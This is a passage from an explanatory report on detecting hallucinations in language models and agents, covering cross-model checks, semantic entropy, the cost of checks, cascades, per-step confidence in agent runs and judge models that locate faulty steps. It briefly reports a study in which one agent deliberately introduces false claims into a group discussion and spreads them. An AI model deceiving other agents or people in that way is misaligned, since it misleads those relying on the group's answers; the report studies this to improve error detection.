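Choosing a second model from another company may help less than people hope. Gorbett and colleagues used probes to read from each model's hidden states whether it treated a claim as true. The correlation between two models' errors was 0.26 for pairs from different families and 0.36 for pairs from the same family. But the share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower for pairs from different families (8.9% versus 9.8%), and with another type of probe it was slightly higher. Some models that were the only one from their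 family in the study were less accurate than average, which cancelled part of the benefit. On average, disagreement between two models exposed only about 40% of the more accurate model's errors.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models are both wrong, more accurate models are more likely to give the same answer. The best available second model may therefore share more of the first model's remaining errors. Adding more models doesn't necessarily help. In the Colombian test, a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions.

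One way to find some shared errors without knowing the right answers is to ask models about a claim and its opposite. Gorbett and colleagues asked, for example, whether 61 is smaller than 72 and, separately, whether it is larger. If two models both accept both claims, they share at least one error. After the researchers corrected for the models' tendency to say yes, such contradictions accounted for 30% to 78% of the shared errors in text answers, depending on the question set. The same method would improve the test with prime numbers, since a model that says yes to everything would contradict itself by also agreeing that 3691 is not prime. The method can't catch a model that accepts the false claim and rejects the true one.

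Tan and colleagues instead have the second model read the first model's answer, and a probe trained on labelled examples scores the second model's hidden states. They then take a weighted average of this score and one from a probe on the first model. On consistent errors by Llama-3.1-8B in science, the combination raised the AUROC from 0.79 to 0.87. On answers by Qwen2.5-7B, large second models helped much more than small ones. With the largest, the best weight for the first model's probe was zero. Much of the gain may therefore come from the second model's broader knowledge.

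A second model is still worth trying for catching consistent errors in open answers, and the 9.6% is encouraging. But it has to be run on answers where the first model's samples agree, so a system that calls it only when those samples disagree will miss these errors.

### Right answers that look uncertain

Some questions have several right answers. If a model is asked to name a French city and gives a different one in each of ten samples, all ten answers are right, but semantic entropy is 2.30 nats, the maximum for ten samples. Each answer gets its own cluster because the clustering rule tests only whether answers entail one another, not whether they contradict one another.

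Statisticians distinguish aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from the question or the data and would remain even if the model knew everything, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from missing knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues don't separate the two and note that doing so would improve their method.

Ambiguous questions cause the same problem, and benchmarks contain many of them. One PopQA question is "Who was the composer of 'Hello'?", and the expected answer is Masaharu Fukuyama. Many songs have that title, and Qwen's answers in the Detectability Gap study were Bruno Mars, "a covered pop song" and "various songs". The answers do disagree, but asking which song the user meant would help more than a warning about hallucination.

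Clustering that is too fine also produces false alarms. In the BSkyB example, where the model gave the launch date as "1998" once and "1 October 1998" twice, the entropy is 0.64 nats. Two answers of G12C and one of G12D would get the same score, although only the second set contains an error.

The looser rule that Farquhar and colleagues use for biographies can group contradictory answers together. It treats two answers as matching if either one entails the other, so "1998" matches "1 October 1998". But if one sampled answer about sotorasib is just "KRAS", it matches both "KRAS G12C" and "KRAS G12D". A program that compares new answers with only the first member of a cluster would put all three together if "KRAS" came first, and report zero entropy. Checking a few dozen clusters by hand is therefore worthwhile before trusting the scores.

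Sample comparison can flag a correct answer when the model is unsure of it. If the model gives C a 60% probability, its main answer is the correct G12C, but about four in ten samples will disagree. Zhang and colleagues describe a similar case in which ChatGPT's main answer about a senator was right but several of its samples were wrong. Simhi and colleagues found many low-certainty answers to questions that the model had earlier answered correctly every time.

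Whether a flagged correct answer counts as a false alarm depends on the purpose. Ganesh and colleagues argue that a correct answer that changes with the prompt deserves as much caution as a wrong one, because the next user may phrase the question differently. That makes sense for a company deciding whether to rely on a model for a type of question, but a reader checking a single answer would still call the flag a false alarm.

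False alarms matter more as models get better, because they make up a larger share of the warnings. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers and 50 are wrong. In 30 of these the error varies between samples, and in the other 20 it stays the same. A detector flags 80% of the varying errors, 10% of the consistent errors and 10% of the correct answers. It catches 26 errors and flags 95 correct answers, so about four in five warnings are false. If a better model made only 10 varying errors and the same 20 consistent ones, the detector would catch 10 errors and flag 97 correct answers, so about nine in ten warnings would be false.

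## What does each check cost, and can they be combined to cost less?

Every warning takes somebody's time to look into, and most checks cost money before they produce one. Besides the original answer, a check may need more generated text, comparisons between texts, or searches. For sample comparison:

cost = samples × cost of one sample + comparisons × cost of one comparison

A knowledge check generates less text but has to look things up:

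cost = splitting the answer + claims × (searches per claim × price of a search + cost of one verdict)

A token-probability score needs none of this, because the model already calculated the probabilities to write the answer. If the vendor supplies them, computing the score takes only a little extra arithmetic.

### Pricing one eight-sentence answer

A biography of eight sentences and 200 tokens is close to the average of the GPT-3 passages that Manakul and colleagues tested. If each sentence makes three claims, the biography contains 24 claims.

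To check an eight-sentence biography with 20 samples, SelfCheckGPT's prompt variant generates 20 new biographies and calls a judge model 160 times, once for each pair of sentence and sample. The natural language inference (NLI) variant makes the same 160 comparisons with a small model that costs very little to run.

Measuring semantic entropy for a short answer usually takes ten samples. If all ten agree, the program compares each of the nine later answers with one cluster, which makes 9 pairs. If all ten differ, there are 45 pairs. The program tests each pair in both directions, so it runs between 18 and 90 entailment tests. A biography needs the claim-by-claim version, which takes 18 new answers per claim, or 432 for this biography.

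A knowledge check with one search per claim needs 24 searches and 24 verdicts.

Anthropic's product page for *Claude Fable 5.2* lists prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. OpenAI and Anthropic both list web search at $10 per 1,000 searches, plus the cost of the tokens in the results. Generating the biography from a 50-token prompt costs $0.0084. The table assumes that a SelfCheckGPT judge call uses 250 input tokens and 5 output tokens, and that a verdict uses 1,100 input tokens, mostly search results, and 20 output tokens.

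| Check | Extra model calls | Searches | Cost | Multiple of the answer's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0 | 0 | about $0 | 0 |
| One verdict by the model on its own answer | 1 | 0 | $0.003 | 0.3 |
| SelfCheckGPT with NLI, 20 samples | 20 | 0 | $0.17 | 20 |
| Knowledge check | 25 | 24 | $0.49 | 58 |
| SelfCheckGPT with prompts, 20 samples | 180 | 0 | $0.52 | 62 |
| Semantic entropy for each claim | 481 | 0 | $0.56 | 67 |

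The knowledge check costs slightly less than the two most thorough ways of comparing samples, even though it has to search the web. Search fees are about half of its cost. But the cost depends heavily on how much text each search returns, and rises to $1.26 with 5,000 tokens of evidence per claim instead of 1,000. A system like EAVer, which averaged about three searches per answer, would spend only three cents on search fees.

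For SelfCheckGPT, the judge calls cost twice as much as the samples, but a cheaper model can make them. At Anthropic's listed price for the older Claude Sonnet 4.5, $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, the total falls from $0.52 to $0.30. The judge can be a different model from the one that wrote the text. With four samples, Manakul and colleagues' scores had a correlation of 76.47 with human labels when ChatGPT judged GPT-3's biographies, and 73.11 when GPT-3 judged its own.

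### Reasoning tokens, discounts and delay

These figures assume that the model answers straight away. A reasoning model may write thousands of hidden tokens first, and vendors generally charge for them as output. If each biography takes 1,800 reasoning tokens, one sample costs $0.08 instead of $0.0084, and 20 samples cost $1.61. If the judge reasons for 500 tokens before each "yes" or "no", its 160 calls would cost an extra $3.20.

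OpenAI lets customers set the reasoning effort of GPT-6 Astra from low to maximum, so one could draw the samples at low effort. But those samples would measure how certain the model is when it reasons briefly, which may differ from how certain it was when it wrote the answer.

Two discounts help with large jobs. Under Anthropic's rate card for the earlier Mythos 5.1, batch processing halves the price but slows the reply, which suits a company that checks yesterday's answers overnight. Caching lets later calls reuse a text that an earlier call has read. For Fable 5.2, Anthropic charges 1.25 times the input price to store a text for five minutes and $0.20 per million tokens to read it again. Checking 24 claims against a 10,000-token document would cost about $0.15 in input with caching, compared with $1.92 if the model read the document 24 times at full price.

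Unlike the price, the delay depends on whether calls run at the same time. Suppose a model writes 50 tokens a second, and a search or a short verdict takes one second. SelfCheckGPT's 20 samples use the same prompt as the main answer, so all 21 responses can start together and finish after about four seconds. The 160 judge calls can then run at once, adding one second. On a machine that handles one call at a time, the same work would take about four minutes.

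A knowledge check can't start until the answer exists, and each step needs the result of the one before. Splitting the biography into claims takes about seven seconds, and the searches and verdicts bring the total to nine. Checking the claims in parallel doesn't shorten that sequence, and a second round of searches adds two more seconds. For an agent, checking every step multiplies both the cost and the waiting time by the number of steps.

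### Where extra computing bought accuracy

Li and colleagues timed the detectors in OpenHalDet on Llama-3.2-3B, using one GPU and up to 100 questions from each of four datasets. The table combines those times with the AUROCs from their full tests of the same model.

| Detector | Seconds per 100 answers | Question answering | Mathematics | Science | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 4.5 | 0.712 | 0.666 | 0.513 | 0.544 |
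| Stated confidence | 10.9 | 0.630 | 0.551 | 0.510 | 0.540 |
| Self-evaluation | 173.9 | 0.685 | 0.758 | 0.577 | 0.774 |
| Word overlap between samples | 435.3 | 0.710 | 0.688 | 0.666 | 0.719 |
| SelfCheckGPT with NLI | 441.1 | 0.698 | 0.766 | 0.558 | 0.562 |
| SelfCheckGPT with BERTScore | 444.0 | 0.712 | 0.675 | 0.741 | 0.683 |

Drawing five samples per answer took nearly all the time. Counting shared words and running a neural network over the samples differed by only nine seconds per 100 answers, so there is little reason to economize on the comparison. This no longer holds when the judge is a large commercial model, as in the biography example.

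On question answering, methods that took almost 100 times as long as perplexity did no better. On mathematics, SelfCheckGPT with NLI scored 0.10 higher than perplexity, and on science the BERTScore variant scored 0.23 higher. Perplexity may do badly there because it averages over long reasoning in which most tokens are easy to predict. On code, self-evaluation beat every sampling method in the table and took less than half the time, although the code tests are small.

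Two of the other timings are misleading. SAR, which weights samples by their relevance to one another, appears to take 5.1 seconds, but it uses the same five samples as the slower methods, so the figure apparently leaves out the time to draw them. The semantic entropy probe has the longest time, 453 seconds, because that includes the time to draw its training samples. Once trained, it scores an answer in under a millisecond.

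SAPLMA took only 4.6 seconds, but that excludes the cost of labelled answers. At the $4 per biography that Min and colleagues paid their annotators, 1,000 training examples would cost $4,000. Using fewer labels seems to make SAPLMA worse at detecting hallucinations. In the timing runs, where it had at most 60 answers per dataset to learn from, its average AUROC was 0.583, compared with 0.725 on the same four datasets in the full benchmark. Tests that small are noisy, so the true drop could be smaller.

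### Drawing fewer samples

The simplest way to save money is to draw fewer samples every time. Drawing four samples instead of 20 would cut the cost of checking the biography with SelfCheckGPT's prompt variant from $0.52 to $0.10. In the tests by Manakul and colleagues, this reduced the correlation with human labels by less than two points out of 100.

A system can also draw three samples, stop if they agree, and otherwise continue to ten. If it stops early on 60% of questions, it draws an average of 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 10 = 5.8 samples, 42% fewer than always drawing ten. The remaining questions take longer, because the system has to compare the first three samples before drawing more.

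The loss comes from samples that agree by chance. Suppose the model gives three meanings probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. The chance that three samples all match is 0.6³ + 0.3³ + 0.1³, or 24%, so the system would treat about one in four such questions as settled. Requiring five matching samples lowers this chance to 8%, but raises the average number of samples to seven if the same share of questions stops early. The Bayesian estimator in *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* needed 41% fewer samples for the same performance, which suggests that careful statistics can make savings of this size without much loss.

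### Asking again only about the key facts

Most of the text in 20 new biographies has nothing to do with any particular fact under test. Gupta, Panicker and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Is the Key*, introduce a method called CONFACTCHECK that asks about the facts directly:

1. A standard language tool finds the names, dates, numbers and other key facts in each sentence.
2. A small model writes one question for each fact, with that fact as the expected answer.
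3. The language model answers each question once, with little or no randomness.
4. A judge model decides whether each new answer matches the original fact.
5. For the facts that match, a statistical test looks at the probabilities of the five likeliest tokens. If it can't rule out that they are all equally likely, the fact counts as hallucinated after all.

A sentence's score is the average of its facts' scores. In one example, a model writes that Argentina won the World Cup in 1978, 1986 and 2006. When asked for the years, it answers 1978, 1986 and 2022, and the mismatch reveals the error.

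On short answers to Google searches, this took an average of 3.8 model calls, while SelfCheckGPT's prompt variant used 20 samples. The time fell by much less, from 13.4 to 9.5 seconds with Llama 3.1, probably because of the extra steps and a slower way of generating the answers. For the biography, 24 short questions and one judge call would cost about $0.02 at Fable's prices, compared with $0.52 for SelfCheckGPT.

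By AUC-PR, CONFACTCHECK matches or beats SelfCheckGPT's prompt variant in four of six comparisons on questions, but it trails in both comparisons on biographies:

| Test | CONFACTCHECK, Llama 3.1 | SelfCheckGPT, Llama 3.1 | CONFACTCHECK, Qwen2.5 | SelfCheckGPT, Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google searches | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Multi-step questions | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| WebQA, simple factual questions | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
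| GPT-3 biographies | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.90 |

Guessing would score 0.73 on the biographies, so with Llama 3.1 the cheaper method achieves about two thirds of SelfCheckGPT's improvement over chance for a twentieth of the price.

Choosing the facts carefully made little difference. When Gupta and colleagues replaced the key facts with random words, scores on the three question sets changed by at most 0.02. The probability test made more difference for Llama, raising its WebQA score from 0.56 to 0.66, but it raised Qwen's scores by at most 0.03. The test needs token probabilities, which closed models may not provide. Gupta and colleagues suggest passing a closed model's output through an open one, although the check then measures the open model's probabilities instead of the closed model's.

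The questions can also be too vague. For example, "Who was the building named after?" has no clear answer without the original sentence. The check can also miss an uncertain fact, because the model answers each question only once, with little randomness, and its most likely answer may happen to match the original. The probability test is meant to catch such cases, but it could miss an answer with a 60% probability, which is far from a tie between five options.

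### Calling a second model only in doubtful cases

In *Verify when Uncertain*, Xue, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) tested how much methods based on a model's agreement with itself could still improve. They trained a neural network on labelled answers to predict errors from the similarities between every pair of a model's samples. The best existing methods performed almost as well. A better formula for the same samples is therefore unlikely to help much, and extra money is better spent on new information.

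Their source of new information is a second model, which they use selectively:

1. The first model gives ten samples, and an entailment model measures how much they differ on average.
2. If the difference is below a low threshold, the system accepts the answer. If it is above a high threshold, the system flags the answer.
3. In between, the second model gives ten samples of its own, and the system decides by how much the two models' answers differ.

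If the system consults the second model on a share p of questions, the extra computing relative to the first model's own samples is roughly:

extra cost = p × size of second model / size of first model

If the first model has 7 billion parameters and the second has 70 billion, running the second on every question adds ten times the compute used by the first, but running it on only 30% of questions adds three times.

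Xue and colleagues tested 20 pairs of models on three question sets. Consulting Llama-3-70B as the second model raised the AUROC by up to 0.07 to 0.10 on average. The next table shows the share of questions that had to go to Llama-3-70B to keep part of that gain.

| Question set | For 70% of the gain | For 95% of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (general knowledge) | 48.5% | 86.5% |
| TriviaQA | 43.0% | 78.5% |
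| Natural Questions | 39.5% | 72.0% |

Keeping nearly all the gain therefore saves only 13.5% to 28% of the calls to the second model, while accepting 70% of the gain can save more than half. If disagreement with the second model were useful only in doubtful cases, a narrow middle band should have been enough. The band had to be wide, which suggests that the first model seems sure about many of the errors worth catching, or that many of its apparent errors are right answers.

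A smaller second model can offer a better balance between accuracy and computation. When the first model was Llama-3-70B and the second was Llama-2-13B, the best results came from using the smaller model on an intermediate share of questions. The system also needs labelled answers to set its thresholds. Xue and colleagues used 400, and thresholds chosen on one set of questions worked nearly as well on other questions from the same dataset.

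### Choosing a detector for each question

Cherif proposes using a small classifier to choose the detector for each answer. The classifier predicts the risk of hallucination from features such as the question's complexity and subject, and whether the answer contains numbers. Low-risk answers go to an NLI check, medium-risk ones to self-consistency and high-risk ones to self-evaluation. Cherif counts the NLI check as needing no extra runs of the language model and the other two as needing five each. If 40% of answers go to NLI, the system averages three extra runs per answer, about 1.7 times fewer than if every answer went to self-evaluation.

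Cherif puts the AUROC at about 0.634, compared with 0.688 for self-evaluation alone. That is a considerable loss when chance is 0.5, and 0.634 is an estimate that Cherif calls an upper bound. It matches a weighted average of the three detectors' scores:

0.40 × 0.584 + 0.25 × 0.638 + 0.35 × 0.688 = 0.634

Sending answers to the three detectors at random, in the same proportions, would give the same figure, so the result is not evidence that the risk classifier sends each answer to the right detector. Self-consistency also costs as much as self-evaluation here and scores lower, so it makes little sense to use it for medium-risk answers. Using self-evaluation for both medium and high-risk answers would raise the estimate to 0.646 at no extra cost. Cherif tested only small models here, so even the ranking of the detectors may not hold for larger ones.

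### A cascade, and the errors it lets through

A cascade runs a cheap check on every answer and sends only the ones it flags to an expensive check. In the earlier example, 50 of 1,000 answers are wrong, with 30 errors that vary between samples and 20 that stay the same. If each answer is an eight-sentence biography, a cheap check that draws four samples and compares them with an NLI model costs about $0.034 per answer. It flags 80% of the varying errors (24), 10% of the consistent errors (2) and 10% of the correct answers (95), for a total of 121 answers.

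Those 121 answers go on to the knowledge check at $0.49 each. Suppose it catches 70% of the errors it receives, slightly better than the best checkers in the EAVer comparison, and wrongly flags 5% of the correct answers.

| | Knowledge check on all answers | Cascade |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost | $487 | $93 |
| Varying errors caught, out of 30 | 21 | 17 |
| Consistent errors caught, out of 20 | 14 | 1 |
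| Correct answers wrongly flagged | 48 | 5 |

The cascade costs 81% less, avoids nearly all the false alarms, and still catches most of the varying errors. But it misses almost every consistent error, because the samples agree and the answer never reaches the knowledge check. Even a perfect knowledge check would catch only 26 of the 50 errors, because the other 24 never reach it. The two-stage method of Xue and colleagues has the same gap, because it accepts any answer when the first model's samples agree closely enough.

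Making the filter more sensitive would send many more correct answers to the knowledge check. If consistent errors score about the same as correct answers, as Tan and colleagues found for semantic entropy, a filter that flags half of the consistent errors will also flag about half of the correct answers. The knowledge check would then have to process about 500 answers. The filter would also miss a larger share of errors if better models made fewer varying errors but just as many consistent ones.

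It is better to send some answers to the knowledge check whether or not the repeated answers agree. A company could look up every drug dose and court citation, however often the model repeats it. It could also check a random tenth of the 879 answers that the filter accepts. This would cost $43 and find only one or two errors, so it is a poor way to catch mistakes, but over several months it would show how many the filter misses.

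A second model offers a cheaper way to find errors among the accepted answers. One sample from it for each of the 879 would cost about $7 at the same prices. Suppose it disagrees with 40% of the 24 remaining errors, the share Gorbett and colleagues found on yes-or-no claims, and with 15% of the correct answers. About 138 more answers would then go to the knowledge check, costing $67. The whole system would cost $167 and catch 25 errors, compared with 35 for $487. The 15% is a guess, and two biographies by different models are harder to compare than two short answers, so a company would need to measure both rates on its own data. The system would still miss errors that both models make, unless they concern something it always looks up.

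## Do these checks work for agents that act over many steps?

Those costs are for checking a single answer. An agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools and reading the results, and it may make dozens of decisions before it answers. Its trajectory is the full sequence of reasoning steps, tool calls and observations. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, a review of 120 papers with some new experiments, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) argue that methods built for single answers only partly carry over to trajectories.

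*Beyond Final Answers* (Badave, Borse and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which a user asked a team of agents whether the water flow in a chiller, an industrial cooling machine, had been abnormal in a certain week. One agent downloaded the sensor data and confirmed that it covered the water flow. Another ran an anomaly detector on the data, but the detector returned nothing. A summarising agent then answered that there were anomalies. The answer looks reasonable by itself, and only the trajectory shows that it had no basis.

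### Comparing an agent's possible actions

Sample comparison can pause the agent at every step, draw several possible next actions without carrying them out, and measure how much they differ. Drawing five samples at each step of a 50-step task adds 250 decisions to the original 50. Each decision must also read the history so far. If every step adds 1,000 tokens, the extra decisions read about 6.4 million tokens, which would cost $51 at Fable 5.2's listed input price. Caching could cut this to about $1.30. Output tokens would cost extra, but the total may be acceptable for an important task.

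Deciding whether two actions agree is harder. Lin and colleagues point out that two different database queries may return the same result, while two identical calls may return different results if the environment changes between them. For example, one query might find French customers by country name and another by country code. As with Python functions, an entailment model can't reliably recognize that these are equivalent. Running both queries and comparing the results would help, as long as the queries only read data. Even then, the results of two wrong queries could match by accident, for example because both are empty.

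For an agent that browses the web, whether two actions are equivalent depends on the goal. Typing a product's name into a search box and opening a menu of products may lead to the same page. Lin and colleagues conclude that, for each kind of task, semantic entropy over actions needs a separate rule for which actions count as the same.

The alternative is to run the whole task several times and compare the outcomes instead of the individual actions. But outcomes can differ for reasons unrelated to the model's certainty. If two runs report different prices for a flight, the model may have misread one of them, or the airline may have changed its price. Reruns can also do damage. A company can run a coding agent on five copies of its software, but it can't let an agent email the same customer or make the same payment five times.

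The evidence for checks that use less compute also has gaps. Token probabilities and a trained classifier did well on single tool calls in OpenHalDet, but those tests involved no long history. Lin and colleagues found no paper in their review that tested whether hidden-state probes trained on factual questions can predict which actions in a long run are correct.

### When an error becomes part of the context

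Samples drawn in the middle of a run all start from the same history, including any mistakes in it. Suppose the user asks about Chiller 6, and at step 3 the agent could read an equipment list in two ways. Five samples at that step might split three to two, which would be a useful warning. But if the agent then writes "the unit is Chiller 9" in its notes, all five samples at step 10 may request data for Chiller 9. The entropy would then be zero even though the run has already gone wrong, and a detector that checks only the later steps would treat the run as safe.

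Lin and colleagues cite findings that fit this pattern. A model may keep defending a false claim it made earlier, even if it can recognise the claim as false when shown it separately. They also cite work by Lathkar (2026), in which partial supporting evidence made a model more confident while its content got worse. An agent's long-term memory can cause the same problem if the agent stores a guess without recording how confident it was, then later retrieves the guess as a fact.

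Errors don't always grow as they pass through a system. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) ran 500 chains in which two or three models wrote about a topic such as photosynthesis or the Roman Empire, each reading the earlier texts first. They scored every text from 0 to 1, with higher scores meaning that its claims matched reference facts more poorly. In the chains of three, the average score fell from 0.422 for the first text to 0.272 for the last. Of the claims they traced from one text to the next, 54.6% were corrected or weakened and 7.3% got worse. However, factual accuracy, which they measured separately, slipped from 0.789 to 0.769, and later models deleted or wrongly "corrected" some claims.

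The models correcting one another may explain little of the improvement. GPT-5.3's average score across the study is exactly the average for all first texts, and Llama's is exactly the average for all third texts, so GPT-5.3 seems to have always written first, DeepSeek second and Llama third. Llama might have scored 0.272 without reading the other models' texts. Reversing the order in half of the chains would have shown whether the improvement came from correction or from differences between the models.

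Jamshidi (2026), in *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs*, had six agents discuss 1,317 factual questions over five rounds. Without interference, the rate of false claims fell to 0.94 times its starting value by the last round. When one agent deliberately introduced false claims in the first round, the rate rose to 1.28 times. Discussion thus seems to reduce a group's ordinary mistakes but can spread a falsehood that one member keeps asserting.

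Disagreement between the agents was still somewhat informative. Their average entropy was 0.166 in the undisturbed discussions and 0.623 in those with a dishonest agent. Low entropy usually meant the group agreed on the right answer, but some groups agreed on a false one.

Both studies compare different agents with one another, and none of the agents used tools. To test directly whether agreement rises after an error, researchers would have to sample one agent repeatedly just before and just after the error enters its context. Agreement probably does rise, given how models generate text, but how much and how often are uncertain.

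### From reliable steps to a reliable run

An agent that gets each step right 98% of the time sounds dependable. If the steps succeed or fail independently, and one failure ruins the task, its chance of getting through 50 steps is:

0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36

False alarms build up in the same way. If a detector wrongly flags 5% of correct steps, and the false alarms are independent, the share of flawless 50-step runs with at least one alarm is:

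1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.92

To flag only 5% of flawless runs, the detector would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.1% per step, and with a threshold that strict it would miss more real errors. Statisticians have methods for monitoring a process continuously without this build-up of false alarms. Lin and colleagues consider adapting these methods to agents an open problem, because the agent's own actions produce the evidence the monitor assesses.

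Steps are rarely independent, because each one builds on what came before. This can change the result enormously. Take three invented agents that each fail at any given step in 2% of runs:

| How the failures are spread | Runs with no failed step |
|---|---|
| Independently | 36% |
| All in the same 2% of runs, where the agent misunderstood the task from the start | 98% |
| Never more than one failure in a run | 0% |

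The last figure is zero because the 2% failure rates of the 50 steps add up to 100%, so every run contains exactly one failure. A detector that gave every step a 98% chance of success would be perfectly calibrated for all three agents. Calibration at each step is therefore a very poor guide to how often the whole task will succeed.

Lin and colleagues prove that correct confidence at each step isn't enough to work out an agent's chance of completing the task. In their example, one fair coin flip decides whether each of an agent's two steps succeeds. If both steps succeed on heads and fail on tails, each step succeeds half the time, and so does the task. If the first step succeeds only on heads and the second only on tails, each step still succeeds half the time, but the task always fails. In both cases, 50% is the correct confidence for each step, but multiplying the two gives 25%, which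 is wrong for the task.

The size of the effect can be calculated with the formula for the errors that two models share, using successes in place of errors. If each of two steps succeeds 90% of the time, the chance that both succeed is 81% if their outcomes are independent and 85.5% if their outcomes have a correlation of 0.5.

For any number of steps, there is a product that always gives the right answer:

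P(all steps succeed) = q₁ × q₂ × … × q_T

Here q₁ is the chance that the first step succeeds, and each later q is the chance that a step succeeds given that every earlier step did. Estimating these chances takes many labelled runs, since only runs with no earlier failure can be used to estimate a later q, and fewer of them remain at later steps. Of 1,000 runs by the agent with independent failures, about 364 would get through all 50 steps without a failure.

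The formulas also assume that an agent can't recover from a failed step, but real agents often retry a call or change their plan. One could instead label a step as successful only if the task can still succeed after it. Lin and colleagues note that this definition removes the coin example in which the task always fails, because a first step that guarantees that the second will fail no longer counts as a success. But nobody can observe during the run whether the task can still succeed, which is what the detector is meant to estimate.

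### Confidence on real trajectories

Lin and colleagues tested these effects in four models across three experiments, with runs of up to 50 steps. They measured calibration separately at several points in the runs, comparing the agent's confidence at each point with how often the task went on to succeed.

Combining confidence estimates from all points in a run can hide serious overconfidence late in the run. Suppose an agent states 70% confidence 900 times early in its runs and 100 times late in them. If 75% of the early cases and 25% of the late ones end in success, the overall success rate is exactly 70%, and the agent appears perfectly calibrated. Lin and colleagues similarly found late overconfidence in their data only when they analyzed the points separately.

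The agents' stated confidence also didn't consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number. Such a baseline is very weak because it has no information about what the agent did. It can learn, for example, that runs still going after 40 steps tend to end badly.

Steps depended on one another more in some experiments than in others. In chains of questions, Lin and colleagues found a small positive correlation between step errors in only one of four conditions, where the model reused its reasoning in a shared context, and even there the evidence was weak. In ALFWorld, a simulation in which agents carry out household tasks through text commands, both models showed a clear positive correlation, so multiplying the actual success rates of the steps underestimated the success rate of whole runs at every length beyond a few steps.

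Multiplying the agent's stated confidences adds another error, which can work in the opposite direction. If an agent states 99% confidence in steps that each succeed 95% of the time, the product over 20 steps is 82%, but if the steps are independent, all 20 succeed only 36% of the time. In the question chains, overconfidence outweighed everything else, so the product was too high. Assuming independent steps to correct for an agent's overconfidence could therefore give an estimate that is too high or too low.

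Newer methods try to use the order of the steps instead. According to Lin and colleagues, SAUP gives more weight to uncertainty at critical points, and UProp samples alternative paths to find the decisions where uncertainty matters most. In navigation tasks, Darabi and colleagues (2026) found that changes in uncertainty over time can signal problems, such as an agent going back and forth between two places. These methods address the right problem, but they still rely on the agent's own uncertainty, so they may miss a misunderstanding that doesn't raise it.

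When to interrupt an agent depends on the consequences of an error as well as its likelihood. Two actions with the same 10% risk of error can call for different treatment, because opening the wrong file is easy to undo but sending an email to the wrong person is not. A warning is most useful before an action that can't be reversed. Lin and colleagues therefore recommend estimating how much better the outcome would be with an interruption than without one.

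### Can a judge find where a run went wrong?

A judge model can read the whole trajectory, which avoids resampling actions. *AgentHallu* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models as judges on 693 trajectories, 443 of which ended in a wrong answer. The trajectories came from seven agent systems, averaged 7.6 steps, and covered general knowledge, science, mathematics, everyday assistance and tool use. Each judge had to decide whether a trajectory contained a hallucination and, if so, identify the responsible step, defined as the earliest one that, if corrected, would have led to the right answer.

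The table shows the share of all runs that a judge classified correctly, and the share of hallucinated runs in which it found the right step:

| Judge | Runs classified correctly | Right step, all errors | Right step, reasoning errors | Right step, tool-use errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.8% | 41.1% | 64.4% | 14.6% |
| GPT-5 | 70.6% | 32.7% | 57.6% | 4.9% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 66.1% | 33.4% | 44.9% | 19.4% |
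| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 55.4% | 19.0% | 27.1% | 7.8% |
| Random guessing | 49.5% | 8.7% | 10.3% | 7.2% |

Flagging every run would have classified 64% of them correctly, so even GPT-5's 70.6% is a small improvement. Tool-use errors, such as a missing call or a wrong input, were by far the hardest to locate, and the five commercial models averaged only 11.6% on them. Liu and colleagues suggest that the judges had trouble tracking the environment's state, which changes with each call. An input can look correct but refer to a folder that the agent deleted two steps earlier.

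Longer runs made the task harder. GPT-5 found the right step in 40.3% of runs with up to five steps and in 23.9% of those with 11 or more. Some of that drop is expected because a longer run has more steps to choose from.

Showing the judge one step at a time, and stopping at the first error it reported, raised GPT-5's figure from 32.7% to 42.7% and DeepSeek's from 19.0% to 35.9%. It hardly changed how well either model distinguished good runs from bad ones. GPT-5's average token use per run rose from 7,426 to 25,454. The gap would be much larger on long runs if the judge reread the history at every step. With 50 steps of 1,000 tokens each, one reading at the end takes 50,000 tokens, while rereading after every step takes almost 1.3 million.

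These scores are probably lower than the same judges would get on ordinary runs, because Liu and colleagues removed every trajectory on which four of the 13 judge models they tested fully agreed. This removed easy cases, but it would also have removed any errors that all four models missed in the same way. The labels were hard to produce, as human annotators initially agreed on the responsible step only 77.9% of the time and settled the rest by discussion. The judges date from 2025, and current models may do considerably better.

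Qiu and colleagues tested newer judges on errors planted in factual passages and real agent trajectories. In the trajectories, they inserted an unsupported assumption into a plan, a wrong tool or input into a call, or a misreading of a tool's result. They concentrated on subtle errors because agent software often uses fixed rules to catch obvious ones, such as a badly formatted call.

Fourteen models judged sets with equal numbers of altered and unaltered trajectories, so giving the same verdict every time would score 50%. GPT-5.4 had the best English score, 72.4%, just ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro. In Chinese, Gemini scored 64.6%, while the other 13 models stayed near chance, between 46% and 55%. No model answered "uncertain" in more than 2.2% of cases, although most had used that option far more often on factual passages. The models thus seem far too confident when they judge trajectories.

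In English, Gemini identified the first faulty turn in 76% of altered trajectories. Its predecessor did so in 41% of cases in AgentHallu, but the two figures aren't comparable because the tests use different trajectories and AgentHallu removed the easy ones. A planted error may also be easier to spot if it doesn't quite fit the text around it.

Qiu and colleagues trained two small Qwen models as judges on 5,000 pairs of examples, each pair containing a correct version and one with a planted error. The models improved on new examples of the same kind but did worse on trajectories from AgentHallu. A company that trains a judge on planted errors should therefore test it on errors its agents have made.

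### An audit of industrial agents

The chiller example comes from a collection of 225 trajectories that Badave and colleagues built from 42 industrial maintenance tasks. Separate agents handled sensor data, equipment failures, forecasting and work orders. Human reviewers spent 8 to 12 minutes on each trajectory and found hallucinations in 68.3% of them.

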